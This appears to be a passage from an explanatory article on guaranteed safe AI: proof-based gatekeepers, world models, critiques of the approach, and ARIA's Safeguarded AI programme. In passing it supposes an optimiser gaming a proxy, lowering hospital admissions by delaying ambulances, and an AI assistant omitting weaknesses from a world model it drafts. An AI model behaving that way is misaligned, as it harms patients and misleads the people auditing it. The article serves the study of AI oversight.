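The original wording also fails for systems that affect many people. Suppose an AI system reschedules deliveries and so changes the timing of 100 million miles of driving, without making the driving more or less dangerous. At the 2013 American death rate, about one person dies over that distance either way. But crashes depend on split-second timing, so the victims would probably be different people. The probability that somebody dies who would otherwise have lived is about 66%, even though the expected number of deaths is unchanged. The specification could avoid this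 by counting only "direct" or "foreseeable" harm, but those words would then need definitions.

The meaning of "done nothing" changes over time. On the day an AI system takes over a grid, doing nothing means leaving the human operators in charge. Ten years later, when the operators have gone, it may mean a blackout, and the specification would permit almost anything less harmful than that. The designers could instead compare the system with competent human operators, but they would need a model of those operators.

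As Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, "harmed" is vague too. They cite formal definitions of harm and causation, but a definition still has to specify whether losing a job or receiving a small dose of radiation counts. "Someone" may or may not include people who are not yet born. The period also matters, because a bound on harm within one day excludes a cancer that appears 20 years later.

Engineers could train a neural network to recognise harm, or use an easily measured substitute, such as hospital admissions. But a system that searches hard for ways to meet the specification may lower admissions without making anyone healthier, for example by delaying ambulances. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The substitute has to be more accurate for more capable systems.

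Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety share these difficulties, because they too need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for. They also point out that a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. "The car does not hit anyone" is much easier to formalise than "the camera software recognises every pedestrian". This is a good answer for a car, because a collision is a physical event, but it helps less with a chatbot, because the harm a chatbot causes depends on what people do with its answers.

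### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Formal verification usually covers only a system's software. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used it to rule out certain faults in the onboard software, but they had no proof that the descent would succeed or that no transistor was defective. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and computer and software faults account for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%. Critics of guaranteed safe AI expect that proofs about AI systems will also cover only the software, with rough estimates for everything else.

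Dalrymple and colleagues give the general reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. They also argue that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the gatekeeper might approve, including the rarest consequences of each. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't audit. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a possible trade-off between accuracy and readability in models of human behaviour.

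Biology is a good test of the disagreement. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and critics conclude that nobody will soon be able to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless. Defenders reply that such a proof isn't needed. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, which only requires proof that the machine compares every order with a list and refuses any match.

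The list avoids the biology, but it misses any pathogen not on it, including any that an AI might invent. Dalrymple and colleagues also give a more ambitious example, in which an AI verifies that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence is below a set limit. The defenders are right about the list but not about this more ambitious example.

Critics also doubt that anyone could collect enough data about the present state of the world to start the calculation. A map of one millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes. But a bound doesn't always need the exact starting state. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring of stiffness k keeps the same total energy. If that energy is at most E, the spring never stretches further than √(2E/k), wherever the weight starts and however fast it moves. Supermartingale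 certificates apply the same idea to systems with random events. Missing data therefore makes a bound looser rather than impossible, provided somebody finds a suitable quantity to play the role of energy, which nobody has done for a brain or an economy.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling human behaviour as nondeterministic, so that the bound holds whatever people do. For a chatbot, this means assuming that some reader will put each answer to the worst possible use. Almost any useful answer could then lead to harm, so the bound would be close to 100%.

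### Does the world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, supports using formal verification alongside other methods. But in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that guaranteed safe AI only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

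He is right that the problem moves, and the two activities need much the same knowledge. A world model also combines the threats into one number and lets a regulator challenge each assumption separately. That is worth the extra effort if engineers can measure most of the important quantities, as they can for a grid. If they have to guess the largest risks, the final number is a guess too, and it would be more honest to give a list of threats.

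Hatfield-Dodds also points out that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too big for existing verification tools. A gatekeeper avoids this problem when the AI produces a plan or a small controller, because nobody has to verify the AI itself. When the product is the language model, as with a chatbot or a general-purpose agent, the objection still applies unless each answer or action comes with its own proof.

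Even if verified tools work, people may want to use unverified ones too. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicitly written software at the tasks machine learning does best. He adds that anyone can turn an AI tool into an agent with a simple loop that prompts the tool for the next action and then carries it out. Dalrymple and colleagues expect guarantees to take less work as developers reuse specifications and proof methods. That would help, but it would not close any gap in ability between verified tools and machine learning.

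Dalrymple and colleagues hope proofs will also help rivals cooperate, because a company or a government could check a competitor's proof without trusting the competitor. They compare this with nuclear treaties. But a proof describes a design, and somebody still has to show that the machine in use follows it. Someone using an AI system over the internet can't tell which program is answering. Ammann treats this as an open problem and mentions cryptographic methods that might help. Until somebody solves it, rivals would probably need inspectors as well as proofs.

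### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA set up its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to show that a gatekeeper could work in practice, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind one. The programme had strands for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In the machine-learning strand, ARIA wanted to use frontier AI to help experts build world models, and to train autonomous systems that people could verify. Nine British teams received funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

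In November 2025, the agency cancelled the main part of the machine-learning strand, worth £18 million, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained to ARIA that every frontier model of the past 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He thought the abilities the strand was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

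The programme later dropped the second phase of its work on applications to physical systems, which had originally aimed to demonstrate a much safer way of providing AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to the website of the programme, which Ammann now directs, one reason is that AI progress has falsified the hypothesis that companies might not give open access to high-risk AI with both helpful and harmful uses. A gatekeeper protects people much less if anyone can get a similar AI without one.

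In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann accepts that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools, and the applications now start with cybersecurity.

Cybersecurity suits proofs unusually well. Ammann's call for proposals concentrates on attacks made purely by "sending bits through wires". An engineer can assume that the attacker can send any bits and still prove that a firewall never passes forbidden traffic. Allowing anything to happen in a model of a road or a hospital would make the bound useless. The firewall proof is about as close to level 5 as a useful system can get, although it still relies on assumptions about the hardware.

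Such attacks account for an estimated 30% to 40% of the cost of all cyberattacks, according to the call, so eliminating all of them would leave more than half of that cost. The rest comes from methods such as deceiving employees, which a proof about software doesn't cover.

The call also warns that specifications may be incomplete and the list of threats may omit real ones. It therefore combines proof with testing in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, then an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and both results guide the choice of the next target.

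The programme has since awarded £22 million to eight projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Projects were due to start from September 2026. Applications for a further round closed on 31 October, with decisions due by 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Ammann's programme website announces the awards but gives no results from the attempts to break the software. One of the earlier application teams has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. It is now working with companies to test AI tools.

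ARIA said it changed its plan because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of agreement, so the change is not evidence that the mathematics fails. But the new projects mostly prove that software stays within its specification. They won't show whether a gatekeeper can bound the probability that a powerful AI system causes a catastrophe.

### What AI provers change

Proofs used to take a lot of labour. According to Ammann's call, verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 operating system kernel took about 27 person-years. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. Critics of guaranteed safe AI accept that AI will probably help find proofs, but they doubt it will help enough, and in time, with building models and writing specifications. They argue that AI at the level of a human expert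 would only add more expert labour to these tasks, and that anything much better would arrive too late.

Finding proofs is already becoming less of an obstacle. In a 2025 benchmark that the call describes, language models received 12,504 formal specifications and had to write programs and prove that the programs met them. They completed 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for verified programming. Today's models would probably do much better. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, so even a score of 100% would not show that AI can write the right ones. A safety claim about a grid would depend on the whole world model as well as the specification, and an error in either could make a valid proof worthless.

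Better provers also can't prove a false bound. If a controller fails once in 1,000 days, no AI will find a valid proof that it fails at most once in a million days, unless the model is wrong. A better prover also doesn't remove the exponential growth in the number of cells when a proof has to check every cell, though it may find a more compact certificate.

Careful human attention is now likely to be the scarce resource. Suppose the grid's world model is 100,000 lines long and an expert can audit 50 lines an hour. One audit would take 2,000 hours, about a working year, while a computer may check the proof within a day. If AI can redesign the controller every week, people can keep up only by reusing the same audited world model for each new controller.

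AI can help with the audit too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could criticise proposed specifications and find cases in which two of them disagree. For example, it could show the pump's designers a patient who is harmed under one definition of harm but not the other. Such cases are very useful for revealing errors, but an audit, like a test, can't show that none remain, and no small program can check whether a definition of harm is the one people wanted.

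An AI that drafts the model and points out its weaknesses needs more trust than one that only searches for proofs, because it could leave out an important weakness. Ammann lists this among the programme's open questions, noting that how much help people can get from AI still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.
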